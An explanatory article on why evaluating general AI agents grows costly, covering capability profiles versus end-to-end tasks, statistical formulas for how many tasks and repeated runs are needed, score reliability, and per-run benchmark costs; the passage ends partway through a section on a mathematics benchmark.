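# The rising cost of evaluating general AI agents, and the use of capability-specific tests

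## What an evaluation of a general agent measures

An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents built on language models write software, search the web, operate desktop programs and answer customers, and the same agent may do several of these. To evaluate an agent, a tester gives it tasks and scores the results. The more kinds of work an agent does, the more the tester has to cover, and each task can take hours and produce a different result when repeated. One way to address this is to use small tasks that each test a single capability, such as memory or planning, either alongside full tasks or instead of them.

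An agent that fails a long task can get the same score whether the cause was memory, planning or a bad tool call. For example, a company asks an agent to move an online shop's order records from one database to another, a programming job that takes it eight hours. An automatic check then places a few hundred test orders, some of the totals come out wrong, and the agent scores 0. The agent may have read in the first hour that the old database holds prices in cents, and lost track of that by the sixth. It may have converted the tables in an order that left no way to compare old totals with new ones. Or a search command may have returned only the first hundred matching files, and the agent assumed the list was complete.

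### The parts of a test

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, so the eight hours on the shop's database are one run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" and recommends several per task because a model's output varies between them. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent ends a run by saying it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

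The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a control loop. A tester never sees the model act without one, and as Anthropic points out, a score for "an agent" is a score for both the model and the scaffold. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic describes a scaffold in which one agent breaks a specification into a list of tasks and another builds the features one at a time, leaving written notes that carry context from session to session. In the shop example, such a scaffold would probably keep the remark about cents in a file, and a model that forgets things over a long run might still pass. Anthropic found that scaffold design had a substantial effect on long coding runs, so a memory score may change when either the model or the scaffold does.

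The database move is an end-to-end task, meaning a whole job that draws on several capabilities at once. A capability is a stable power of an agent, such as remembering or planning, that testers can't observe directly and must infer from scores. A narrow task is designed so that success depends mainly on a single capability. To test memory, a tester might tell the agent about the cents, give it two hours of unrelated routine edits, and then ask it to convert one price. A battery is a set of narrow tasks that together test a list of capabilities. Its result is a capability profile, which gives a separate estimate for each capability. The shop agent's profile might show that it is good with tools, fair at planning, and poor at remembering.

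All of this depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is named after. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of people claiming that a system has mathematical reasoning when the benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) measured its accuracy at answering mathematics problems. The price-conversion task could have the same problem, because an agent with a perfect memory may fail it if the instructions are ambiguous. A failing grade can even hide a strength. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

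### Why a pass rate hides the cause

Suppose the database job succeeds only if the agent's memory and plan both hold up, and suppose the two are independent. An agent whose memory holds up in 90% of runs and whose plan holds up in 40% will pass 36% of the time. An agent with the two figures reversed will also pass 36% of the time. More runs would make the estimate of the pass rate more precise but would not distinguish the two agents, even though the first mainly needs better planning and the second better memory.

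Agents with fairly similar success rates can fail for different reasons. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) used a language model as a judge to sort 1,995 failed runs by cause. GPT-4o-mini had succeeded in 33.4% of its runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 39.9%, and planning errors were the most common cause of failure for both. But the judge attributed 18.3% of GPT-4o-mini's failures to memory, against 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude failed far more often because of changes in its environment. On database tasks, however, the judge found no memory failures for GPT-4o-mini. The mix of causes varies with the task as well as the model, which is a reason for caution when inferring a capability from one kind of task. Both models are now old, and the percentages depend on the judge's accuracy.

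*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found a similar pattern with tools that sometimes break. It grouped failed runs by observable signals, such as how many more tool calls the agent made after the first error. In 48.6% of failures, the agent kept calling tools intensively but never recovered. In 26.7%, it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. Models with similar accuracy failed in different ways. GPT-4o tended to retry repeatedly, while Kimi-K2.6 tended to use too few tools. These groups describe the agent's behaviour but don't identify its cause. An agent might retry the same broken call because it has forgotten the last attempt or because it can't think of another plan.

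People do read the transcripts of failed jobs to find out what went wrong, but this is slow, because a run can have hundreds of steps and a single early decision may have caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing such runs by hand prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can go wrong silently and keep working for hours, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure. That overview also covers Who&When, a benchmark on which language models try to locate the faulty step in a failed run, and reports that even frontier models did so with very low accuracy. Newer models may do better, but finding the faulty step might not explain the error. For example, knowing that the shop agent wrote the wrong unit at step 412 doesn't settle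 whether it had forgotten the remark about cents or misread it.

### Judging by jobs and judging by abilities

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, drew the distinction that underlies most of this work. Task-oriented evaluation asks how well a system does a given job. Ability-oriented evaluation characterises the system by its cognitive abilities, and so asks what power explains its results across jobs. (He says "ability" where this subject now mostly uses "capability".)

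An earlier version of the article, *AI Evaluation* (2014), puts the task-oriented side into one formula:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $M$ is a set of tasks, $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the system's score on task $\mu$, and $p(\mu)$ is the weight the tester gives that task. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is needed because scores vary from run to run. The company with the shop could let $M$ be all the database moves it expects next year and $p$ be how often each kind will come up. $\Phi$ is then the number it needs when deciding whether to hire the agent out for database moves. But changing $M$ or $p$ changes $\Phi$, and the formula gives no reason why an agent that does well on database moves should do well, or badly, at anything else.

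Hernández-Orallo defines an ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of tasks, and without which it performs worse. The ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be sufficient. Driving requires spatial ability, for example, but spatial ability alone isn't enough to drive. He calls tasks instruments and abilities constructs. A tester can write down a task in full, but has to conceptualise an ability first and then find exercises that require it.

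He recommended task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. The builders of a specialised system know which tasks it is designed for, so they can test it on a sample of them. A general system will meet tasks that nobody prepared it for, and evaluators can predict its performance on those only from some property that carries over from task to task. He worried in particular about what he called the big-switch approach, in which a program recognises which known task it is facing and calls the matching specialist routine. With enough routines, such a program would score well on a broad set of tasks without having any general ability.

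Testing abilities instead of jobs doesn't remove that worry. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a program of fewer than 1,000 lines, which Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to answer kinds of IQ question they had already seen. It averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average, and its makers were clear that it wasn't intelligent. Psychologists spent a century establishing which questions go with which abilities in people. Someone has to check separately whether the same question draws on the same ability in a machine.

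He conceded in the same paper that ability-oriented evaluation was at a very early stage, and that task-oriented evaluation was the right kind for applications in engineering or medicine. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) combines the two. It proposes a way to assess "awareness" in artificial systems, meaning the abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, and makes no claim about consciousness. The assessment should give a profile over several dimensions, since a system may be sophisticated on one and minimal on another, and it should predict performance on tasks. The paper warns that one rigid set of tests is unlikely to suit both a language model and a swarm of delivery robots.

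The prediction requirement seems the right one to insist on. If the shop agent's memory is rated poor on a battery of tests, the agent should fail disproportionately on jobs that require remembering something for hours, including jobs outside the battery. If it doesn't, the company has learned little from the rating. Keller and colleagues list, among the field's open questions, how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks.

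### From single games to suites of tasks

For a long time, AI systems each did one thing, so the question of what an evaluation measured hardly arose. Early work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, used toy problems such as moving through a grid or balancing a pole on a cart. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth from there through about 2,000 papers. It separates the environment (the possible states, the available actions and the rules by which one state leads to another) from the task, which adds a goal. The same maze can therefore be used for many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding the traps. Landmark systems were specialists too. Hernández-Orallo remarks that when Deep Blue, the chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov, the research team had really won.

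The Arcade Learning Environment shifted the comparison of agents from single games to a collection of games. Each of its 57 tasks is a classic Atari 2600 game, and an agent's result on a game is commonly its average score over thousands of plays (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026, *Active Evaluation of General Agents*). The aim was to see whether an agent could do well across the suite. This breadth was still limited. Hernández-Orallo judged that many good players in the General Game Playing contest, where programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and then play it, would have been helpless at Atari, and that many good Atari players would have been helpless in the contest.

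The designers began to choose tasks with capabilities in mind when they built DMLab-30. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark's 30 tasks as a challenge to a broad range of "cognitive capabilities". Some are mazes that require short- and long-term memory and sometimes planning, some test vision by having the agent forage for food in natural-looking scenery, and some copy classical experiments from cognitive neuroscience.

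The test suite's usual scoring rule rescales each task so that human performance is 100, caps the result at 100, and averages over the 30 tasks. The cap prevents an agent with superhuman reactions from raising its average with very high scores on a few tasks. An agent that scored 400 on five tasks and 20 on the other 25 would average 83 without the cap and 33 with it. The cap is sensible, but the average still merges memory, planning and vision into one figure, and an agent could reach 33 in many ways.

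Language models then widened the range of tests beyond what game suites covered. Testers now evaluated a single model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and abstract reasoning, and the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) gathered many such tests into one public suite, which can cost thousands of dollars to run in full. Once models could use tools and take actions, benchmarks began to resemble real work. Anthropic describes several of these benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported bug in a real Python project and passes it only if its fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Terminal-Bench includes tasks such as building a Linux kernel from source code, and OSWorld has agents operate a whole desktop computer.

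These are mostly end-to-end tasks. In one respect they are a step backward from DMLab-30, whose designers could name the capability a given maze was meant to challenge. Building a kernel takes planning, memory, knowledge and careful use of tools, in proportions nobody has specified. The realism is useful to anyone who wants kernels built, but it brings back the problem of the shop's database.

### What generality does to the tester

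Lanctot and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe the resulting problem in general terms as having $n$ tasks, $m$ agents, and a way to assess any agent on any task. Eight agents on the 57 Atari games already make 456 pairings. As agents master a wider variety of tasks, evaluating them properly becomes significantly more complex and expensive.

Tests of specific capabilities can also be expensive, for two reasons. Their scores are noisy, so a fair comparison between two agents may take many runs of the same task. The tasks are also often correlated. Agents that do well on one tend to do well on another, so the second task costs as much to run as the first but adds little to the comparison. Lanctot and colleagues address these problems with methods that choose which task and which pair of agents to sample in each round.

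Overlap between tasks is mostly redundant for ranking agents from best to worst, but in a capability profile it can help show what the tasks measure. Suppose two memory tasks, built differently, put agents in nearly the same order, while the planning tasks put them in a different order. This suggests that the two memory tasks measure something in common, and that "memory" may be a fair name for it. With only one memory task, a tester couldn't tell whether an agent did badly because of poor memory or because of a quirk of the task.

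## Why broader abilities call for more measurements

A second memory task doubles the runs a tester spends on memory, and a profile needs a second planning task and a second tool task as well. The total is a product:

$$\text{runs} = C \times T \times A \times K$$

Here $C$ is the number of capabilities (or domains of work), $T$ is the number of tasks for each, $A$ is the number of agents, and $K$ is the number of times each agent runs each task. Each pairing of a model with a scaffold counts as one agent.

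Suppose the company with the online shop only wants an agent for database moves. It might try two agents on 20 moves, three times each, which makes 1 × 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 runs. Then it decides to use one agent for all its office work, which requires ten capabilities. The other factors tend to grow along with $C$. The company now has to test memory in code, email and web pages, so 20 memory tasks become 40. Different jobs suit different scaffolds, so it tries three models with two scaffolds each. Results vary more between runs on longer and more open-ended jobs, so three repeats become five. That makes 10 × 40 × 6 × 5 = 12,000 runs, a hundred times as many as before, although no single factor grew more than tenfold.

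In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The 60,000 runs used over 25 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and covered only one domain, the repair of software bugs.

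As evaluations cover more domains, testers leave most combinations of task, model and scaffold untested. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine benchmarks. The data include 1,117 tasks, 54 models (a model at two levels of reasoning effort counts twice) and 13 scaffolds. Running every combination once would take about 784,000 runs, but the data contain only 29,923, less than 4% of that total. Some of the missing combinations would make little sense, such as a web-browsing scaffold on a programming contest. But the typical benchmark in the set has only two scaffolds, which limits the conclusions its scores can support.

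### How many tasks separate two agents

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. A different draw would have given a different score, so a tester needs enough tasks for a real gap between two agents to stand out from the luck of the draw. In simplified form, his formula for the number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

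where $\delta$ is the gap to detect and $V$ is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' scores. The $z$ terms set the risks of error. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real gap, the squared bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

An agent that passes half its tasks has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. Two such agents on separate sets of tasks have a combined variance of 0.5. Detecting a gap of five percentage points between them therefore requires 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 tasks per agent. The number of tasks is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a ten-point gap requires about 390 tasks per agent and a one-point gap about 39,000.

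Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because neither agent can score higher by getting easier tasks. $V$ shrinks by twice the covariance of the two agents' scores, which is positive when they tend to fail the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired variance is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Near 50%, that is 0.25 instead of 0.5, which cuts the required number of tasks from 1,570 to about 785.

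Few agent benchmarks have 785 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, so if two agents each attempt every task once, the smallest gap between them that a tester can expect to detect is about 6 points. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, which raises that gap to about 15 points.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and tasks made from the same material aren't. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was about three times what it would have been if the questions were independent, so the test is only as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. A battery has the same problem if a tester writes one price-conversion task and generates a hundred versions with different prices, because those versions measure memory much less precisely than a hundred independent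 tasks would.

A tester who wants only an overall score can spread 785 tasks over ten capabilities, about 79 for each. A profile, which scores each capability separately, needs more tasks, because a planning task contributes little to the estimate of memory unless the two capabilities are correlated. With 79 tasks per capability, the smallest detectable gap on any one of them is about 16 points. Detecting five-point gaps on each takes 785 tasks per capability, or 7,850 in total, which means 15,700 runs for two agents. Making ten comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the agents were identical and the tests independent, at least one capability would show a "significant" gap 40% of the time. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, which raises the requirement from 785 tasks per capability to about 1,330.

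### Repeating the same task

So far each agent has attempted each task once. But a score varies for two reasons, the choice of tasks and the luck of each run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two. For $n$ tasks with $K$ runs of each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of one task. Repeats shrink the second term only.

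An agent's score varies enough between runs to matter. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks, its best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a bug in Django, a web framework, show how this can happen. Both began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

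These two runs used temperature 0, where a model should in theory always pick its most likely next word. But rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce differences, and Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation at that temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change the agent that the tester wanted to measure. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. For much the same reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

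Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, each agent must run through the benchmark about nine times to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 times to detect a one-point improvement. On 500 tasks, that is 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent. These figures are lower than Miller's formula would give because the calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed and counts only random variation between runs. An improvement detected this way shows that an agent got better at fixing these 500 bugs, which is a weaker claim than that it got better at fixing bugs in general.

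With a fixed number of runs, a tester gets a more precise score by adding new tasks than by repeating old ones. In the formula of Mustahsan and colleagues, $nK$ is then constant, so the second term doesn't change, while the first falls as $n$ rises. In their example of 400 runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. The example assumes that the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, a higher ratio than they found for any agent they tested. But new tasks also help when runs vary more. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants, differences between runs accounted for 70% of the variance for GPT-4o with web search, and the same calculation gives a standard error 61% lower.

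Repeating tasks becomes worthwhile when no more tasks are available, or when writing a new task costs much more than running an old one. Repeats are most useful when a tester compares two agents on the same tasks, because the comparison already cancels much of the difference in task difficulty. Wang found that the remaining noise usually comes more from the runs than from the tasks. Suppose the paired variance is 0.25, with 0.20 from runs and 0.05 from tasks, a split consistent with his results on a set of mathematics problems. Running each task four times cuts the run part to 0.05. The number of tasks needed to detect a five-point gap then falls from 785 to about 314, but the number of runs per agent rises from 785 to 1,256.

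Repeated runs of the same task also don't count as extra tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks. One led by 0.054 on average, but its lead of 0.300 on a single task contributed 0.060 to that average, more than the whole lead. The author ran each task three times and correctly analysed the data as five paired observations, not fifteen.

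### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average also hides how dependable an agent is, but two other measures show it. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all $k$. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold it was trained with, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues put its pass@5 at 52.9% and its pass^5 at 15.5%.

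If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once and only 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must have been nearly certain to solve some tasks and nearly certain to fail others. Only the tasks in between depend on luck, but there are many of them. On the operations-research problems of *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks in at least one of three runs and 14 in all three. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time.

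Pass@k suits a user who can check the results and keep a good one. The shop can't do that with live order records, so it should care about pass^k. Measuring pass^k requires repeated runs of each task, and a few runs give only limited evidence of reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 74% on a task will still pass ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

### What correlated tasks do to the count

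How much a further task adds depends on how strongly the tasks correlate. The Spearman-Brown formula, from the theory of mental tests, gives the reliability of a score over $n$ tasks whose average correlation is $\rho$:

$$R = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the expected correlation between agents' scores on one set of tasks and their scores on another set of the same size and kind. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the average correlation between tasks for eight benchmarks. We can use those averages in the formula to calculate how many tasks each benchmark would need for a reliability of 0.9.

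| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks it has | Mean correlation | Tasks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line jobs | 89 | 0.30 | 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | software repair | 50 | 0.29 | 22 |
| USACO | programming contests | 307 | 0.17 | 44 |
| GAIA | general assistance | 165 | 0.15 | 51 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 65 | 0.12 | 66 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing research | 45 | 0.10 | 81 |
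| τ-bench Airline | customer service | 50 | 0.08 | 104 |
| Online Mind2Web | web navigation | 300 | 0.03 | 291 |

The figures in the last column are approximate. A correlation that rounds to 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, so rounding alone means the 291 could be anywhere from about 250 to 350. The formula also treats the tasks as interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which applies the formula to a panel of AI judges instead of tasks, describes that assumption as only approximate.

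Both varied tasks and noisy scores lower the correlations in this column, so it isn't a reliable measure of how varied the work is. If two tasks would correlate at 0.30 with the luck averaged out, but half the variance in single runs is luck, the observed correlation is 0.15. Terminal-Bench averages five attempts per task, while the other seven benchmarks mostly record one. It also had 101 agents to Mind2Web's 22, and correlations are higher when agents range more widely in strength. Web navigation may well be more varied than command-line work, but these correlations aren't enough to tell by how much.

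Ndzomga drew random subsets of each benchmark's tasks and compared how agents ranked on them with how they ranked on the full benchmark. With 39 Terminal-Bench tasks, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.98. With 86 Mind2Web tasks, the average was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.54.

Twenty-one tasks are far fewer than 785 because a reliability of 0.9 describes a whole field of agents, most of them far enough apart for a short test to rank. If two agents are only five points apart, 21 shared tasks would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied such pairwise comparisons by replaying finished benchmarks with some of the tasks hidden. Settling at least three quarters of the comparisons with few errors took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, and 90% on SWE-bench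 Verified. With a quarter of the SWE-bench tasks, the verdicts were rarely wrong, but 94% of comparisons remained undecided, partly because Huang required every code repository to be represented in proportion.

This also resolves an apparent conflict. Lanctot and colleagues count correlated tasks as redundant data and wasted computation, yet the benchmarks in the table with the highest correlations need the fewest measurements to rank agents. Both can be true because strong correlation lets a tester who wants a ranking stop early. But a tester who wants a profile needs to find where agents' performance on memory differs from their performance on planning, and tasks that all put the agents in the same order provide little information about that.

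Test theory has a formula for how much harder it is to measure a profile of abilities than a single ability. Suppose the memory score and the planning score each have a reliability of 0.9, and the two correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the difference between them is then (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what they measure, because it is common to both, but leaves the noise in each. Raising the reliability of the difference to 0.8 takes four times as many tasks of each kind. If 21 tasks were enough to rank agents on memory, it would take 84 memory tasks and 84 planning tasks to find out which agents are better at one than the other.

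### What more tasks can't fix

In all of this an agent has meant a model in a particular scaffold. People often want to know about the model alone, and for that, more tasks may not help much. Hardy and colleagues express the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark as

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{na}}$$

with $n$ tasks and $a$ scaffolds. $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ reflects that some models suit some tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ that some models suit some scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the rest. As $n$ grows, two of the terms vanish, but $\sigma_{MA}^2/a$ stays where it is. If that variance is as large as $\sigma_M^2$ and the benchmark has two scaffolds, the reliability can never exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, with any number of tasks.

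On the real leaderboards, the estimated reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most 0.097. These figures are projections from a statistical model, and two or three scaffolds per benchmark are very few for estimating the effect of scaffolds. Still, it is clear enough that adding tasks (a larger $T$) can't make up for testing with few scaffolds (a small $A$).

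It can't fully make up for a small $C$ either. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 when all tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 when the same number is spread over nine. On each benchmark, some models have an advantage that doesn't carry over to the others, and only adding more benchmarks averages these advantages out. Spreading tasks over more benchmarks is therefore an efficient way to improve a ranking, provided the tester is satisfied with a single overall score for each model.

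### Combinations, and the case for measuring less

Ten separate scores may still not be enough, because an agent that does well on memory tasks and on planning tasks might fail when it has to do both at once. The shop agent, for example, has to remember that prices are in cents while it plans the order of the conversion. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs and 120 triples. At only 20 tasks per pair, the pairs would add 900 tasks to a battery of 200, and at 785 per pair they would need over 35,000. No one could test all of these combinations properly, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. End-to-end tasks have an advantage here because each one tests a combination that occurs in real work.

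The strongest reason to doubt that all this measurement is necessary is that capabilities may be closely related. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general factor. If agents' capabilities shared a strong factor of that kind, a short test of almost any one of them would predict the rest. Suppose memory and planning correlated at 0.99 once noise was removed. Measuring the gap between them to a reliability of 0.8 would then take over 900 tasks of each kind, on the same assumptions as before. The gap would be too small to matter to the shop, so nearly every run beyond the first few dozen would be wasted.

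If the factor were that strong, a model's advantage on one benchmark would carry over to the next, and spreading the tasks across benchmarks would gain almost nothing. The jump from 0.44 to 0.75 is evidence against this. But benchmarks differ in their graders and tools as well as in the capabilities they draw on, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with capabilities. Even with a moderately strong factor, an agent could be good at most things and still forget what it read five hours ago, which is the case the shop needs to catch.

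## What it costs to run an agent and to build the tasks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the source of the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. At that price, the 12,000 runs in the shop's ten-capability test would cost about $22,000.

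That money bought a single attempt at each task for most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, and Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford the repeats needed for error bars. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's site, puts the price of eight repeats at about $320,000, which is just eight times $40,000. A tester who only wants a more precise score would usually do better to spend the money on new tasks, but measuring pass^8 takes eight runs of each task. According to a notice on Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard's public site, the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

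### What sets the price of a run

Providers charge for a model by the token, with one rate for the tokens it reads and a higher rate for those it writes. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The number of tokens varies too. A simple scaffold sends the model the whole history of the run again at every step, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step run reads about 2.5 million tokens and a 100-step run about 10 million. Many providers discount repeated text, which softens this effect. (Kapoor and colleagues left such discounts out of their figures for one coding scaffold, so those costs are too high.)

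The widest price gap they report between agents with nearly equal scores comes from Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called BrowserUse completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, or about $13 per completed task. GPT-5 in another scaffold, SeeAct, completed 42% for $171, or about $1.35 per completed task. With 300 shared tasks, a tester can expect to detect only gaps of about 8 points or more, so the two agents may be equally good. The agents differ in both model and scaffold, and the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct.

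Higher spending often did not improve accuracy on HAL. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also compared higher and lower reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Some results are also missing because of cost. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. Such gaps are most likely when an expensive model would be run on an expensive benchmark, and strong models tend to be expensive.

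Coding tasks cost less, but repeated runs are still expensive. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report costs collected from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 for three frontier models, including $760 for GPT-5.5. At that price, the 36 passes that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for detecting a one-point improvement would cost about $27,000. A team tuning an agent would have to pay this again after each change to a prompt or scaffold, unless it settles for detecting only larger improvements.

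### Hardware, time limits and graders

Some tasks need other resources besides tokens. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference without the original code. Each agent had up to 12 hours per paper and a machine with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models. The testers then reran the agent's code on a clean machine, so that an agent couldn't just type in the published numbers. A language model graded the work against 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements across the 20 papers.

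At early 2025 prices, a 12-hour run on one paper with OpenAI's model o1 cost about $400 in model calls, or $8,000 for 20 papers. Grading cost another $66 per paper, for a total of $9,320. The GPU adds about $360 at the $1.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes. Hugging Face puts the whole evaluation at about $9,500. These figures cover one attempt per paper, and Starace and colleagues made three in their main experiment.

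Human graders would have cost far more, because an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. Starace and colleagues therefore compared several models as graders against human verdicts. They chose o3-mini, which judged 83% of requirements correctly at $66 per paper, over o1, which judged 84% correctly at $830. Over hundreds of requirements, many of o3-mini's errors will cancel out unless it is consistently too lenient or too strict.

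A cheaper version of the benchmark grades the agent's code without running it. This version needs no GPU, halves the expected cost of the runs and cuts grading to $10 per paper, so an evaluation costs about $4,200. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, which means that scores on the cheaper version account for less than a quarter of the variation in scores on the full one. Writing plausible code seems to be a fairly different test from getting an experiment to work.

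The cost of one run, calculated by dividing an evaluation's total cost by its number of tasks, can vary considerably. MLE-bench, in the table below, gives agents 24 hours and a GPU for each of 75 past data-science competitions.

| Benchmark | Agent | One evaluation | Tasks | Cost per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 in SeeAct | $171 | 300 | $0.57 | Kapoor and colleagues |
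| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | $760 | 500 | $1.52 | Shi and colleagues |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse | $1,577 | 300 | $5.26 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| GAIA | o3 in HAL's general scaffold | $2,828 | 165 | $17 | Hugging Face |
| MLE-bench | o1-preview | about $5,500 | 75 | $73 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | o1 | $9,320 | 20 | $466 | Starace and colleagues |

The prices come from different dates between 2024 and 2026, so only large differences between them are meaningful. If each of the shop's 12,000 runs were as demanding as a PaperBench run, together they would cost about $5.6 million.

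### Failure at full price

An agent can stop once it solves a task, but a failing agent often continues until it reaches its limit, so a benchmark is most expensive when it is too hard for the agents. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures from Paul Erdős's problem collection, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

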